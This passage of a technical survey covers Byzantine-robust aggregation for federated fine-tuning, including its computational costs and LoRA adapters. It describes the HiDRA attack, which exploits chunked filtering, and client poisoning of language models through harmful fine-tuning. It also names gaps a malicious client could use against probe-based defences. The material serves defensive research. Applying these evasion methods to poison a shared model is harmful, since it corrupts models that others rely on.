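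No-regret filtering, named after a technique from online learning, changes the weights more gradually than ordinary filtering. The server first discards updates that lie far from too many others. It then lowers the remaining weights in steps proportional to 1/d, capping every client's share at 1/(n − f) after each step. According to Zhu and colleagues, the proof for no-regret filtering allows up to a third of clients to be Byzantine, compared with half for ordinary filtering.

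### Where the d² and d³ come from

The covariance matrix has d² entries, and each is an average over n clients, so building it takes about nd² operations per pass. This step dominates the running time of the filters in *Outlier-Robust High-Dimensional Sparse Estimation via Iterative Filtering* (2019). Finding the exact leading eigenvector takes another d³ operations. Choudhary and colleagues give a time of about 150 seconds for this on one processor core when d = 10,000. With cubic growth, a million coordinates would take almost five years per pass.

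Allouah and colleagues give the total computation for CAF as f(nd² + d³). Choudhary and colleagues list filtering at fd³, leaving out the smaller term. They list no-regret filtering at (n + d³)d, which is far larger because its small steps require many more passes. Zhu and colleagues list filtering at n times the figure Choudhary and colleagues give. By any of these counts, the methods require too much computation for large models.

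Memory runs out even sooner. At 4 bytes per entry, the matrix for a single LoRA adapter with 65,536 parameters takes 17 gigabytes, which fits on one accelerator. For a million parameters it takes 4 terabytes, and for a billion it takes 4 exabytes, or 4 million terabytes.

### Splitting the update into chunks

Zhu and colleagues tested filtering on neural networks by cutting each layer's parameters into chunks of 1,000 and filtering every chunk separately, so each covariance matrix took only 4 megabytes. They trained image classifiers with 100 clients, 20 of them Byzantine, and compared their rules with nine others. Filtering and no-regret filtering performed well under every attack, while each of the other rules failed under at least one.

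If each chunk has C coordinates, the total work is of order ndC², which grows linearly with d but with the square of C. In *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, one training step with chunked filtering took 35 seconds for chunks of 1,000 coordinates and 263 seconds for chunks of 5,000.

Chunking makes the attacker's bias depend on d again. If an attacker can cause a bias of b in each of c chunks, the total bias is √c × b after the server joins the results end to end. With chunks of 1,000 numbers, the total is about 32b for an update of a million numbers and 1,000b for an update of a billion. Zhu and colleagues acknowledged that splitting the coordinates into K groups worsens the statistical guarantee by a factor of √K, but they did not test an attack designed to exploit this.

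Each chunk can also pass the server's test when the whole update would fail it. If a Byzantine client deviates by z in each of c chunks, its full update deviates by √c × z along the combined direction. The variance it adds along that direction is c times what the server can detect in any one chunk.

### The HiDRA attack

Choudhary and colleagues designed an attack, HiDRA, that exploits this weakness. The Byzantine clients coordinate to pull the average of every chunk towards zero, while keeping the variance just low enough that the server removes none of them. If the filter works on whole updates, the same strategy can reach but not exceed the bias that the strong guarantee permits. The measured bias against a chunked filter grew with √d, closely matching the prediction.

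The experiments used three small-image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR10) and networks with 320,000 to 1.7 million parameters. The 100 clients had similar data, and 20 of them were Byzantine. The experiments used the chunk size and thresholds of Zhu and colleagues. In several cases, accuracy fell from over 80% to below 10%, whereas earlier attacks lowered it by less than 5%. With filtering, accuracy fell by 87 percentage points on MNIST (from 94% to 7%), 70 on Fashion-MNIST and 62 on CIFAR10. No-regret filtering did no better on the first two datasets and was too slow to run on the third.

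These results are for attackers who know all the honest updates. When attackers knew only the updates their own clients would have sent if honest, accuracy under filtering still fell by 86, 65 and 26 points. When attackers had full knowledge but only 5 of 100 clients were Byzantine, accuracy fell by more than 70 points on Fashion-MNIST.

The attack also works on a larger model. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* tests it on sentiment classification with BERT, a language model with over 100 million parameters. With chunked filtering, HiDRA reduced accuracy from 93% to 44%, about the same as with plain averaging. RandEigen, a filter that compares short projections of whole updates, kept accuracy at 93%. RandEigen also has no fixed threshold for attackers to exploit, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of chunking.

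### Is the bottleneck fundamental?

Choudhary and colleagues argue that no strong aggregator can easily avoid this computational bottleneck. They constructed a set of updates in which the Byzantine ones lie along two perpendicular directions, at about the same distance from the centre as the honest ones. They proved that, given a strong aggregator's output for this set, one can closely approximate the set's direction of greatest variance with only about nd more operations. A fast strong aggregator would therefore give a fast way to find this direction, for which the best exact algorithms they know take d³ operations.

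The proof shows that strong aggregation can't be much easier than finding the direction, but finding the direction is not hard when the number of clients, n, is far below the number of parameters, d. According to the paper's footnotes, approximate methods with the required accuracy take about n²d operations. For 100 clients and a million parameters, n²d is 10¹⁰, while d³ is 10¹⁸.

An exact method exists too, and it uses the table of inner products described for Krum. Let X be the n-by-d matrix whose rows are the updates' deviations from their average. With equal weights, the covariance matrix is XᵀX/n, which is d by d. Multiplying in the other order gives K = XXᵀ/n, which is only n by n. If w is an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ, so that Kw = λw, then

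(XᵀX/n)(Xᵀw) = Xᵀ(XXᵀ/n)w = Xᵀ(Kw) = λ(Xᵀw).

So if λ is not zero, Xᵀw is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix with the same eigenvalue. The argument also works in reverse, so the two matrices have the same non-zero eigenvalues. The server can therefore find the greatest variance and its direction from the small matrix. Building that matrix takes about n²d operations, and finding its leading eigenvector takes about n³.

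Scoring the updates doesn't require computing the direction Xᵀw. The deviations of the n updates along that direction are proportional to the entries of w, so the squares of those entries can serve as the scores. In the five-client example, the Byzantine client's entry is −0.89. Its square, 0.79, is that client's share of the total variance along the direction (131.2 out of 165.4).

For later passes, the server can adjust the table to the new weights and new average in about n² operations, without rereading the updates. The whole filter then takes about n²d + fn³ operations. The next table compares the methods for n = 100, f = 10 and d = 1 million. Its figures, calculated from the orders of growth, omit constant factors.

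| Method | Order of growth | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret filtering with the full covariance matrix | (n + d³)d | 10²⁴ |
| Filtering with the full covariance matrix | f(nd² + d³) | 10¹⁹ |
| Filtering in chunks of 1,000 | ndC² | 10¹⁴ |
| Filtering with the n-by-n table | n²d + fn³ | 10¹⁰ |

With 100 clients, chunking takes about 10,000 times as much work as exact filtering on the whole update. Even one chunk's matrix has 1,000 rows, compared with 100 in the table of inner products.

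For 100 updates of 7 billion numbers, the accelerator assumed for Krum would take 1.4 seconds to build the table and another 0.7 seconds to reread the updates for the final average. The table takes up 40 kilobytes, whereas the covariance matrix would take up almost 200 exabytes. The server needs the same precautions against rounding errors and invalid values as with Krum.

### The power method

The server can also avoid the large matrix by using the power method. It starts with a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by the covariance matrix, which turns the vector towards the direction of greatest variance. If the server stores the full matrix, each multiplication takes d² operations (*Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation*, 2026). Multiplying the vector by X and then by Xᵀ gives the same result without the full matrix, and each of these two multiplications takes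 about 2·n·d operations.

Allouah and colleagues use this method to reduce the number of operations CAF needs to fnd log d, and show that the guarantee changes only by a constant factor. They ran this version on a network with 431,080 parameters without forming the covariance matrix, which would have needed over 700 gigabytes of memory. Their result contradicts the statement in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, published the same year, that all earlier strong aggregators need at least nd² operations.

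The power method needs fewer operations than the n-by-n table only when f log d is smaller than n, so it suits rounds with many clients and few Byzantine ones. It also rereads the updates for every multiplication. With 100 updates of 7 billion numbers and 10 Byzantine clients, it could read them hundreds of times and take around ten minutes, compared with about two seconds for the table.

Zhu and colleagues point out that theorists have also designed strong aggregators that take close to nd operations. Choudhary and colleagues object that one of these takes nd/ε⁶, where ε is the Byzantine fraction, and relies on optimisation software that cannot handle long updates. At 10% Byzantine clients, dividing by ε⁶ multiplies the work by a million. Another requires the operator to know how many directions the attackers use. These objections matter less if n is small, since n²d operations are then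 feasible.

### What strong aggregation guarantees with few clients

When there are far fewer clients than coordinates, strong aggregation takes little computation, but its guarantee is weaker. V is the greatest variance in any one direction among the honest updates the server received. These n − f updates can vary in at most n − f − 1 independent directions, so V is at least 1/(n − f − 1) of their total variance, and it grows with d if the total does.

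Suppose 90 honest clients each send a million numbers, and every number varies independently with standard deviation σ. Their total variance is a million σ², and V is about 11,000σ². With 10 Byzantine clients, CAF then guarantees a bias of at most about 97σ, compared with 1,600σ for Multi-Krum. CAF's limit is much lower, but it still grows with √d in this example.

The remaining error is no larger than ordinary sampling noise. The average of the honest updates is itself about 105σ from the true gradient, because it comes from only 90 noisy updates. Zhu and colleagues' error bound includes a corresponding term that grows with √(d/n), and they prove that no aggregation rule can avoid it. More clients would reduce both the noise and the bias that attackers can hide in that noise.

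Heterogeneous data can remove the advantage over weak aggregators. If the honest clients differ mainly in one direction, V is almost equal to the total variance, and CAF's κ of 0.84 is not clearly better than Multi-Krum's, which lies between 0.5 and 2.6. The server could also mistake the direction in which a few honest clients differ for the direction of an attack and reduce those clients' weights.

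Tests of filtering on whole updates are encouraging but limited. Allouah and colleagues trained image classifiers with 10 honest clients and up to 5 Byzantine ones, using data that differed between clients and adding noise to protect privacy. Under label flipping, CAF reached about 90% accuracy, almost as high as without attackers. The best of the median, trimmed mean and geometric median reached just over 50%. However, the attacks were not designed against CAF, and privacy noise has the same variance in every direction, which favours a strong aggregator.

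*Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (Huang, Shao and Baluta, 2025) applied RandEigen to language models of up to 410 million parameters, with 30 clients. The covariance matrix for the largest model would have taken up about 670 petabytes. The server used RandEigen to remove the influence of clients that had trained on watermarked text, which contains a hidden statistical signal. It succeeded in every setting tested, and the model's error rose by at most 0.34%. However, in tests on a 160-million-parameter model, about half of the clients it filtered out had not used watermarked text. The experiment shows that strong aggregation can run at this size, but not that it would stop clients who adapt their updates to the filter.

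## Finding which resource runs out first

With 100 clients and 7 billion numbers per update, the accelerator assumed earlier takes 1.4 seconds to build the table of inner products for Krum or iterative filtering. The server must first receive and store the updates, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. At 16 bits (two bytes) per number, each update takes up 14 gigabytes, and all 100 take up 1.4 terabytes.

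### Comparing arithmetic, disk and network

An operator can find the limiting resource by calculating how long each resource would need on its own. The next table gives these times for Krum, assuming a 10-gigabit-per-second network connection, a solid-state disk that reads 5 gigabytes per second, and a link that carries 25 gigabytes per second into the accelerator.

| Step | Amount | Time |
|---|---|---|
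| Receive the updates | 1.4 terabytes | 19 minutes |
| Read them once from disk | 1.4 terabytes | 4.7 minutes |
| Copy them to the accelerator | 1.4 terabytes | 56 seconds |
| Compute all inner products | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations | 1.4 seconds |

The network transfer takes 800 times as long as the arithmetic. Sending the new model to 100 clients over the same connection takes another 19 minutes. FedAvg has the same network traffic, so switching to Krum adds only the last three steps, and the server can do much of that work while data are still arriving.

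A larger model does not change which resource is slowest. The inner products take about 2n²d operations and the updates contain 2nd bytes, so d cancels out when the two times are compared. They are equal when

n = (operations per second) / (bytes received per second).

For the hardware above, the crossover is at 80,000 clients per round. For a server without an accelerator that manages 10¹² operations per second, it is at 800. Measurements by Guerraoui and colleagues are consistent with this. Across six models with 80,000 to 128.8 million parameters, the relative slowdown from robustness grew with model size until communication dominated, then stayed roughly constant.

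### Why FedAvg needs less memory

FedAvg can process updates one at a time. The server adds each weighted update to a running sum, discards the update, and divides the sum by the total weight at the end. For 7 billion parameters, the server needs 14 gigabytes for the incoming update and 28 gigabytes for a sum kept at 32-bit precision, however many clients take part.

Barrak (2026), in *Shard the Gradient, Scale the Model*, compared keeping a running sum of the updates with collecting them all before averaging. For 20 clients and VGG-16, an image classifier with 134 million parameters, collecting the updates took a measured 10.8 gigabytes of memory, while the calculated minimum for a running sum is 1.0 gigabyte. Averaging can be done incrementally, but some implementations keep every update, and *FuSeFL* (2025) incorrectly describes this as a requirement of FedAvg.

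Most robust rules cannot work this way. If the first two values for a coordinate are 0.9 and 1.1, either could still be the median, depending on what the other clients send. Krum cannot score an update until it has the others to compare it with. Newer rules often have the same requirement. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025) put the server step's memory use at O(nd), because the server adjusts each client's weight using all the gradients.

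Software for sending large models can reduce memory use, but it does not remove this requirement. *Optimizing Federated Learning in the Era of LLMs* (2025) measured one transfer of a billion-parameter model from server to client in NVIDIA's federated learning framework, simulated on a single machine. Ordinary transmission used up to 42 gigabytes of memory and took 47 seconds. Sending the model in pieces cut the peak to 23 gigabytes and took 50 seconds. Streaming it from a file cut the peak to 19 gigabytes but took 170 seconds. A billion 32-bit numbers occupy only 4 gigabytes, so temporary copies and other overhead probably account for most of the peak. The test did not include aggregation.

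### Working in blocks

A robust rule needs all the updates, but not all in memory at the same time. The server can write them to disk as they arrive, and 1.4 terabytes fits on one ordinary solid-state drive. The order in which the server reads them back then matters a lot.

A program that loops over the 4,950 pairs and fetches both updates each time reads 139 terabytes, which takes 7.7 hours on the assumed disk. Keeping one update in memory while comparing it with the others roughly halves this. Building the table of inner products in blocks is much faster. The server reads the same million coordinates from every client, 200 megabytes in total, before moving to the next million. It then reads each update only once, which takes less than five minutes for all the clients.

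Krum rereads only the 14-gigabyte update it selects. If f = 10, Multi-Krum has to reread up to 90 updates to average them. The coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean read each block only once. If all clients send their coordinates in the same order and at the same pace, these two rules need no disk, but the other clients must then wait for the slowest one.

A server running Krum could also avoid storing the updates by keeping only the table and asking the selected client to resend its update. A Byzantine client might send something different the second time, so the server would have to keep a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of each original update and check the new copy against it.

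### Splitting the work across servers

Several servers can share the work if each handles a different range of coordinates. Barrak did this for FedAvg with short-lived cloud functions, each averaging the same slice of every client's update. The result is identical to ordinary averaging. With 20 clients and VGG-16, averaging took 182 seconds with one function and 11 seconds with 16 in parallel.

The functions spent nearly all of that time reading from cloud storage, which delivered only 45 to 68 megabytes per second to each. For GPT-2 Large, a language model with 774 million parameters, each of four functions spent 255 seconds reading and 2.9 seconds averaging. Barrak tested no robust rule, but Krum needs about 28 times as many operations as averaging for 20 clients. If its arithmetic also took 28 times as long, it would take about 80 seconds, still less than a third of the reading time.

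The median and trimmed mean can also be split across servers in this way, because they treat each coordinate independently. For distance-based rules, each server computes an n-by-n table of squared distances between the n client updates, using only its own coordinates, and the servers sum their tables before selecting updates. The tables are so small that exchanging them adds almost no traffic.

| Rule | Reads of the stored updates | What the servers exchange |
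|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | none | nothing |
| Coordinate-wise median, trimmed mean | one | nothing |
| Krum | one, plus the selected update | n-by-n tables |
| Multi-Krum, Bulyan, nearest-neighbour mixing | up to two | n-by-n tables |
| Geometric median or iterative filtering, using inner products | up to two | n-by-n tables |

Adding the tables is essential because running Krum or a filter separately on each server would bring back the weakness of chunked filtering that the HiDRA attack exploits.

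### Training without a central server

*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021) spreads both the traffic and the aggregation over the clients. It builds on all-reduce, a standard way for machines to compute an average together. With n clients, each client cuts its gradient into n parts, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. It then combines the n versions of its assigned part and sends the result to everyone. Each client sends about 2d numbers in total, regardless of the number of clients. For 100 clients and 7 billion parameters, each client sends about 28 gigabytes, whereas a single server would receive 1.4 terabytes.

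To resist Byzantine clients, they replace the average of each part with centred clipping. This finds a point x that satisfies

Σ (gᵢ − x) × min(1, τ/‖gᵢ − x‖) = 0,

where gᵢ is client i's version of the part. Without the second factor, x would be the average. The factor limits each client's pull on x to a length of τ, so a huge gradient has no more influence than a moderately distant one.

A client might also combine its part dishonestly. To prevent this, clients publish hashes of their gradient parts and of the combined results. They then jointly draw a random direction, and each publishes the inner product of that direction with its limited pull. If the combining client did its work correctly, these inner products sum to zero. The checks add traffic of order n² per client, which is much smaller than d for a large model.

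Randomly chosen validators also recompute other clients' gradients, and the group bans anyone caught cheating. When 7 of the 16 clients training an image classifier were Byzantine, the group usually banned all 7 within 150 steps. But the validators need access to the other clients' training data, so the method suits volunteers training on public data, not hospitals or phone users with private data.

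### What happened in real training runs

Three studies timed robust rules during training, and a fourth timed them on random vectors.

| Study | Hardware | Model | Clients | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggregaThor | servers with 16 processor cores, 10 gigabits per second | 1.75 million parameters | 19, with f = 4 | aggregation took 27% to 52% of the time |
| Garfield | servers with 20 processor cores, two 10-gigabit links | ResNet-50, 23.5 million parameters | 18, with f = 3 | communication caused 75% to 86% of the overhead, aggregation less than 11% |
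| Byzantine-tolerant all-reduce | 16 cloud machines with one T4 GPU each | ALBERT-large, about 18 million parameters | 16, up to 7 Byzantine | aggregation took roughly 1% to 16% of a step |
| Multi-Bulyan | one GTX 1080 Ti GPU | random vectors of up to 10 million numbers | 7 to 39 | Multi-Krum was faster than a standard median for up to 17 clients |

Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2019) report the largest share of time spent on aggregation, in *AGGREGATHOR*, a robust training system built on Google's TensorFlow. Aggregation took 27% of the time with Multi-Krum, 35% with the median and 52% with Bulyan. Multi-Krum took 19% longer than ordinary TensorFlow to reach half the final accuracy, and Bulyan took 43% longer. The model was so small that a whole training step took less than a second. Damaskinos and colleagues point out that aggregation's share falls when gradients take longer to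 compute, and Multi-Krum and Bulyan did scale better with the number of clients on the larger ResNet-50.

The median took longer than Multi-Krum even though it needs fewer operations in theory. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2019), in *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension*, found the same on a GPU. With 10 million numbers per update, Multi-Krum was faster than the median in the machine-learning library PyTorch for up to 17 clients. Their own rule, multi-Bulyan, which applies Bulyan's second step to averages produced by Multi-Krum, was faster than that median for up to 15. The GPU's small on-chip memory limited their multi-Bulyan program to fewer than 24 clients. Guerraoui and colleagues later wrote a median that ran almost as fast as averaging, so the quality of the code evidently matters more than the order of growth with so few clients.

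The all-reduce timings are less clear. Gorbunov and colleagues report 28.56 seconds per step, 23.96 on communication and 4.60 on aggregation. This breakdown cannot be right, because the two parts add up to the whole step and leave no time for computing gradients. Their separate timings of centred clipping are much lower, at 0.36 to 0.94 seconds on a CPU and 0.04 to 0.09 on a GPU. By either set of timings, aggregation took a small part of the step.

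In all three training studies, the machines exchanged gradients at every step. Federated clients usually train for many steps between uploads and often have slower connections, so aggregation should take an even smaller share of their time.

Among these studies, Garfield timed robust rules on the largest model, a VGG image classifier with 128.8 million parameters. A model with 7 billion parameters is 54 times as large. The rules' resource use grows linearly with the number of parameters, so extrapolating is reasonable for the arithmetic, but none of the studies tested updates too large for the server's memory.

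### Costs outside the server

Robust rules can also increase the number of rounds. El-Mhamdi and colleagues trained a small image classifier with 11 honest clients. Multi-Krum and multi-Bulyan reached almost the same accuracy as averaging, but the median did worse because it uses less of the information in the updates. In the AggregaThor tests, the median kept up with averaging when clients computed each gradient from 250 examples, but never reached the same accuracy with 20. Every extra round repeats the training, the upload and the download, which can add far more time than a slower aggregation rule does.

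Other defences require more communication or computation from clients in each round. Parsa and colleagues' method needs two exchanges per round, because clients must evaluate a provisional model before the server sets their weights. They argue that faster convergence can make up for this. Draco computes every gradient 2f + 1 times on different clients. In Damaskinos and colleagues' comparison, its throughput was at least ten times lower than that of the TensorFlow-based systems.

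Robustness can occasionally save network time. Damaskinos and colleagues let 8 of their 19 clients use a fast protocol that does not resend lost data, and relied on Multi-Krum to tolerate the damaged gradients. When the network lost 10% of packets, this system reached 30% accuracy more than six times faster than ordinary TensorFlow. However, these 8 clients count toward f, which leaves less protection against real attackers.

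### Costing a rule before adopting it

The procedure below uses the example of 30 hospitals that fully fine-tune a model with 7 billion parameters, with the server hardware assumed above.

1. Multiply n by d and by the bytes per number. The hospitals send 420 gigabytes per round. With adapters of 7 million numbers they would send 0.42 gigabytes, which any server can hold in memory.
2. Divide the total by the server's network speed, which gives 5.6 minutes. Then check the slowest client. A hospital with a connection of 100 megabits per second needs 19 minutes to upload its 14 gigabytes, so that hospital sets the pace. Add the time to send the model back, and count every exchange the rule requires.
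3. Compare the total with the server's free memory, leaving room for temporary copies. Barrak's functions needed about three times the size of their input, plus 450 megabytes. If the updates don't fit, count how often the rule reads them from disk. Each full read takes 84 seconds here.
4. Find the largest table the rule builds. An n-by-n table has only 900 entries here, and computing it takes a fraction of a second. If the rule builds a d-by-d table, look for an equivalent method that uses the n-by-n table, and reject the rule if there is none.
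5. Time the actual program on random vectors with the real n and two different lengths, such as 5 and 10 million numbers. If the time doubles, scale it up to the real d. If it quadruples, the program contains a step that grows with d². Time iterative rules under attack as well, since Gorbunov and colleagues' clipping needed two to three times as many iterations while attackers were active.
6. Train a smaller model without attackers and count the rounds each rule needs to reach the target accuracy. If a rule needs 20% more rounds than FedAvg, add 20% to the total time for training and communication, as well as the extra time for aggregation.

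## Reducing what clients send

Shorter updates take less time to receive, store and compare, so an operator should first try to reduce the update length d. This is usually done with LoRA adapters, but zero-order fine-tuning lets a client send as little as one number per round.

### The size of an adapter update

A language model with 7 billion parameters, 32 layers and a width of 4,096 has 64 adapters if each layer has rank-8 adapters on two weight matrices. Each adapter has 65,536 numbers, so d is 4,194,304. At two bytes per number, a client sends 8.4 megabytes per round.

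With 100 clients, Krum then takes about 6 × 10¹⁰ operations, compared with 10¹⁴ for full updates. By the usual rule of thumb, the smaller number is less than the computation needed to train the model on two tokens. The 100 updates occupy 0.84 gigabytes in total, so the server can keep them in memory. The next table extends the example to more clients, assuming the same network connection and accelerator.

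| Clients | Size of all updates | Krum's operations | Time to receive the updates | Time for all inner products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.84 gigabytes | 6 × 10¹⁰ | 0.7 seconds | under 1 millisecond |
| 1,000 | 8.4 gigabytes | 6 × 10¹² | 7 seconds | 0.08 seconds |
| 10,000 | 84 gigabytes | 6 × 10¹⁴ | 67 seconds | 8 seconds |
| 100,000 | 840 gigabytes | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 11 minutes | 14 minutes |

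Robust rules are therefore practical for fine-tuning large models when clients send adapters, at least up to several thousand clients per round. Mahdavi and colleagues, who made a version of the claim that robust rules are too resource-intensive for this fine-tuning, tested TinyGuard on adapters themselves.

Adapters shorten the updates but leave just as many pairs to compare, so the n² term remains. As with full updates, the arithmetic starts to take longer than the network transfer at about 80,000 clients. Current practice involves far fewer clients, and the language-model experiments described below used between 3 and 50.

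Iterative filtering still needs the n-by-n table, because the covariance matrix for 4.2 million numbers would take up 70 terabytes.

A smaller d also limits the single-coordinate attack on Krum, which can shift one number in the adapter by about 2,048 standard deviations of the honest clients' values, compared with 84,000 for the full model. But one number in an adapter affects many of the model's weights. Each entry of B multiplies a whole row of A, so changing it alters 4,096 weights.

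### Why A and B cannot be treated separately

The model uses only the product BA, but the server receives A and B separately. Suppose both matrices are single numbers. One client sends B = 1 and A = 3, and another sends B = 3 and A = 1. Either update alone would add 3 to the weight, but averaging B and A separately gives 2 × 2 = 4. Jeon, Her and colleagues (2026), in *FedPA-LoRA*, trace this error to cross terms in the product of the averages, where one client's B is multiplied by another client's A.

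Now suppose the second client sends B = −1 and A = −3. Its product is still 3, but the averaged factors are both zero, so the average loses a change that both clients agree on. *Beyond Factor Aggregation* (Chen, Liu and Zhu, 2026) describes the general problem. For any invertible r-by-r matrix Q, where r is the rank, the factors BQ and Q⁻¹A have the same product as B and A. Infinitely many pairs of factors therefore describe the same change to the model, and the result of any rule that works on the raw factors depends partly on the arbitrary choice of which pair each client sends.

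Krum could reject an honest client whose factors A and B differ from everyone else's, even if their product matches. This is unlikely if all clients start each round from the same A and B and train only briefly, because their factors then stay comparable. A Byzantine client, however, can choose any factors. *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that factors that each pass a separate check can still combine into a harmful update.

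The obvious fix is to multiply out each client's factors and aggregate the products. For the example model, this turns 4.2 million numbers per client into 1.07 billion. The average of n products of rank r can also have a rank of up to nr, so the server must find the closest matrix of rank r to get back a small adapter. The standard method is the singular value decomposition (SVD), which takes about w³ operations for a matrix of width w.

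Jeon and colleagues timed this step against cheaper ones:

| Server's method | RoBERTa-large, 10 clients, rank 4 | Llama 3-8B, 6 clients, rank 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average A and B separately | 0.03 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| Average the full products, then apply the SVD | 4.7 seconds | 152.4 seconds |
| Apply the SVD to a small core matrix | 0.08 seconds | 0.12 seconds |
| Use a randomised approximation | 0.05 to 0.06 seconds | 0.06 to 0.09 seconds |

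The third method gives the same result as the second without forming the full products. The server places the clients' B matrices side by side and stacks their A matrices, so that multiplying the two gives the sum of all the products. It then splits each of these long, thin matrices into a set of perpendicular unit vectors and a small square matrix. Only the product of the two small matrices needs an SVD. With 6 clients and rank 8, this product has 48 rows and columns, and with 100 clients it would have 800. The work grows with n²wr². The randomised version reduces this to nwr² but adds a small error.

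FedPA-LoRA is a training method, not a defence, and a single Byzantine client can still ruin its average. But the algebra also works for robust rules. Jeon and colleagues use the following identity on the client side, to measure how far a client's product lies from a reference:

‖BᵢAᵢ − BⱼAⱼ‖² = ⟨BᵢᵀBᵢ, AᵢAᵢᵀ⟩ + ⟨BⱼᵀBⱼ, AⱼAⱼᵀ⟩ − 2⟨BᵢᵀBⱼ, AᵢAⱼᵀ⟩.

The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Every matrix inside them is only r by r. A server can use the same identity to fill the n-by-n table of distances between clients' products. For 100 clients and the example model, this takes about 3 × 10¹¹ operations, five times as many as comparing the raw factors but about 50 times fewer than comparing the full products. The distances no longer depend on how a client chose its factors.

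Krum suits this approach especially well because it returns one client's A and B unchanged, so the server needs no SVD. Multi-Krum and iterative filtering average several products and can then use the core-matrix method. The coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean have no such shortcut, because they need the individual entries of every product and their output generally does not have a low rank. The rules that seemed to need the least computation for full updates are therefore harder to apply correctly to adapters.

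Clients can also share a fixed A and train only B. Averaging B then averages the products exactly, d falls by half, and a bound on the bias in B also bounds the bias in the product, but the adapter is less flexible. In Jeon and colleagues' tests with 10 honest clients, fixing A gave an average accuracy of 82.7% on five language-understanding tasks, compared with 85.2% for averaging A and B separately.

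Exact averaging does not guarantee a better model either. The full-product method with an SVD averaged only 80.9% in the same tests, mainly because of one task. Jeon and colleagues suggest that the SVD interrupts training because clients receive different factors in place of the ones they had been improving. FedPA-LoRA, which lets clients keep their own factors between rounds, averaged 91.5%, but its clients also kept private output layers, so its comparison with shared models is uneven.

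### Recognising harmful adapters

Some recent defences look for signs of an attack in the adapters. *Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise clients that fine-tune on harmful conversations. Its input is the change in the first layer's B matrices, scaled to unit length. For the example model, that is 65,536 numbers per client. The probe converts a weighted sum of these numbers into a probability that the client is malicious. The operator trains it beforehand on labelled updates from a simulated run.

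Safe-FedLLM has three versions. The step-level version checks the update after each local training step and keeps a tally for every client. The client-level version checks only the final update and averages the results over the rounds. In the shadow-level version, each client trains a second adapter solely for the probe to check. All three multiply a client's FedAvg weight by a trust score, and the server skips any round in which the average score is very low.

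Tao and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with rank-8 adapters and 10 clients, of which the server picked 3 per round. The table gives results for Llama on one pair of data sets when 3 of the 10 clients were malicious. The scores measure how safely the final model responds to harmful requests, first by matching patterns in its answers and then by having another language model judge them. Higher scores mean safer responses.

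| Method | Pattern-matching score | Model-judged score |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, all clients honest | 90.8 | 75.8 |
| FedAvg | 51.7 | 14.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 51.5 | 11.4 |
| Multi-Krum | 60.2 | 20.6 |
| Safe-FedLLM, client-level | 84.4 | 66.0 |
| Safe-FedLLM, step-level | 88.9 | 76.4 |
| Safe-FedLLM, shadow-level | 91.9 | 77.1 |

The probes clearly worked, but the test was almost impossible for the older rules to pass. With three clients in a round, Krum's proof does not cover even one Byzantine client. With 3 malicious clients among 10, a random group of three also has an 18% chance of containing a malicious majority, which no rule can defend against using the updates alone. The results therefore do not show that Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean fails on adapters when enough clients take part.

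The majority limit does not apply to the probe because the operator already has labelled examples. Even with half the clients malicious, the shadow-level version had a pattern-matching score of 94. The other two versions were less consistent. On Qwen with the same data sets and 3 malicious clients, they scored about 70, while the shadow-level version scored 98.

Training took 2 hours 40 minutes, only five minutes longer than with FedAvg. The shadow-level version also doubled the number of trained parameters, from 3.4 to 6.8 million, and nearly doubled GPU memory use, from 21 to 41 gigabytes.

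The requirements may matter more than the overhead. All clients must start from the random adapter used to train the probe, and each base model needs its own probe. The probe also becomes less accurate as the model changes, so the step-level and client-level versions fix every client's trust score after 20 rounds. A client could behave well until then and attack afterwards. A shadow adapter avoids this drift, but the server never adds it to the model, so a Byzantine client could train it honestly and send a harmful main adapter. Tao and colleagues tested neither attack, only clients that trained on bad data.

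Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning*, instead look for attackers in A alone, using a method called Horus. They found that B varied so much between honest clients that it would cause false alarms, while A stayed fairly stable. Horus computes the singular values of A, which measure how strongly it acts in each of its r main directions. An attack may spread this strength more evenly than usual or concentrate it in a few directions. Horus scores each client by its distance from the round's average in both respects and removes those with the highest scores. It then gives more weight to clients whose main direction aligns with the previous round's global adapter.

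The experiments covered three small-image datasets, six attacks and three degrees of data heterogeneity, with 10 clients, 2 of them malicious. Horus had the highest accuracy in 49 of the 54 combinations. On CIFAR10, it beat the best competing rule by an average of 2.7 percentage points. The models were small image classifiers, and clients adapted only the first and last layers, so the disagreement with Safe-FedLLM about A and B may come from differences in the models and attacks.

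Horus takes little computation because the server analyses each small matrix once and doesn't compare matrices in pairs. But its protection has two evident gaps. With 10 clients, the suggested cut-off at the 95th percentile removes only one client per round, whether there are no attackers or two. The scores and weights also don't depend on the size of B, so a Byzantine client could send an ordinary A with an enormous B and dominate the average, as it could under FedAvg.

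*Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing*, published in October 2026, describes the most elaborate of these defences, which compares groups of clients. The server summarises each update as a short vector and groups each client with its nearest neighbours, and these groups form the edges of a hypergraph. A neural network passes information between clients in the same group, then reconstructs the group memberships. The server gives little weight to clients whose memberships are poorly reconstructed or whose summary has changed sharply since the previous round.

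The tests used a Qwen-2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and a Llama-3.2 model with 1.2 billion. Five honest and two malicious clients trained them for 50 rounds to sort news articles and questions by topic. The malicious clients kept their updates close to the current global adapter to avoid detection. The table shows accuracy averaged over the rounds. FoolsGold, one of the competing defences, gives less weight to clients whose updates remain similar to each other over time. FLTrust compares clients' updates with one the server computes from its own clean data.

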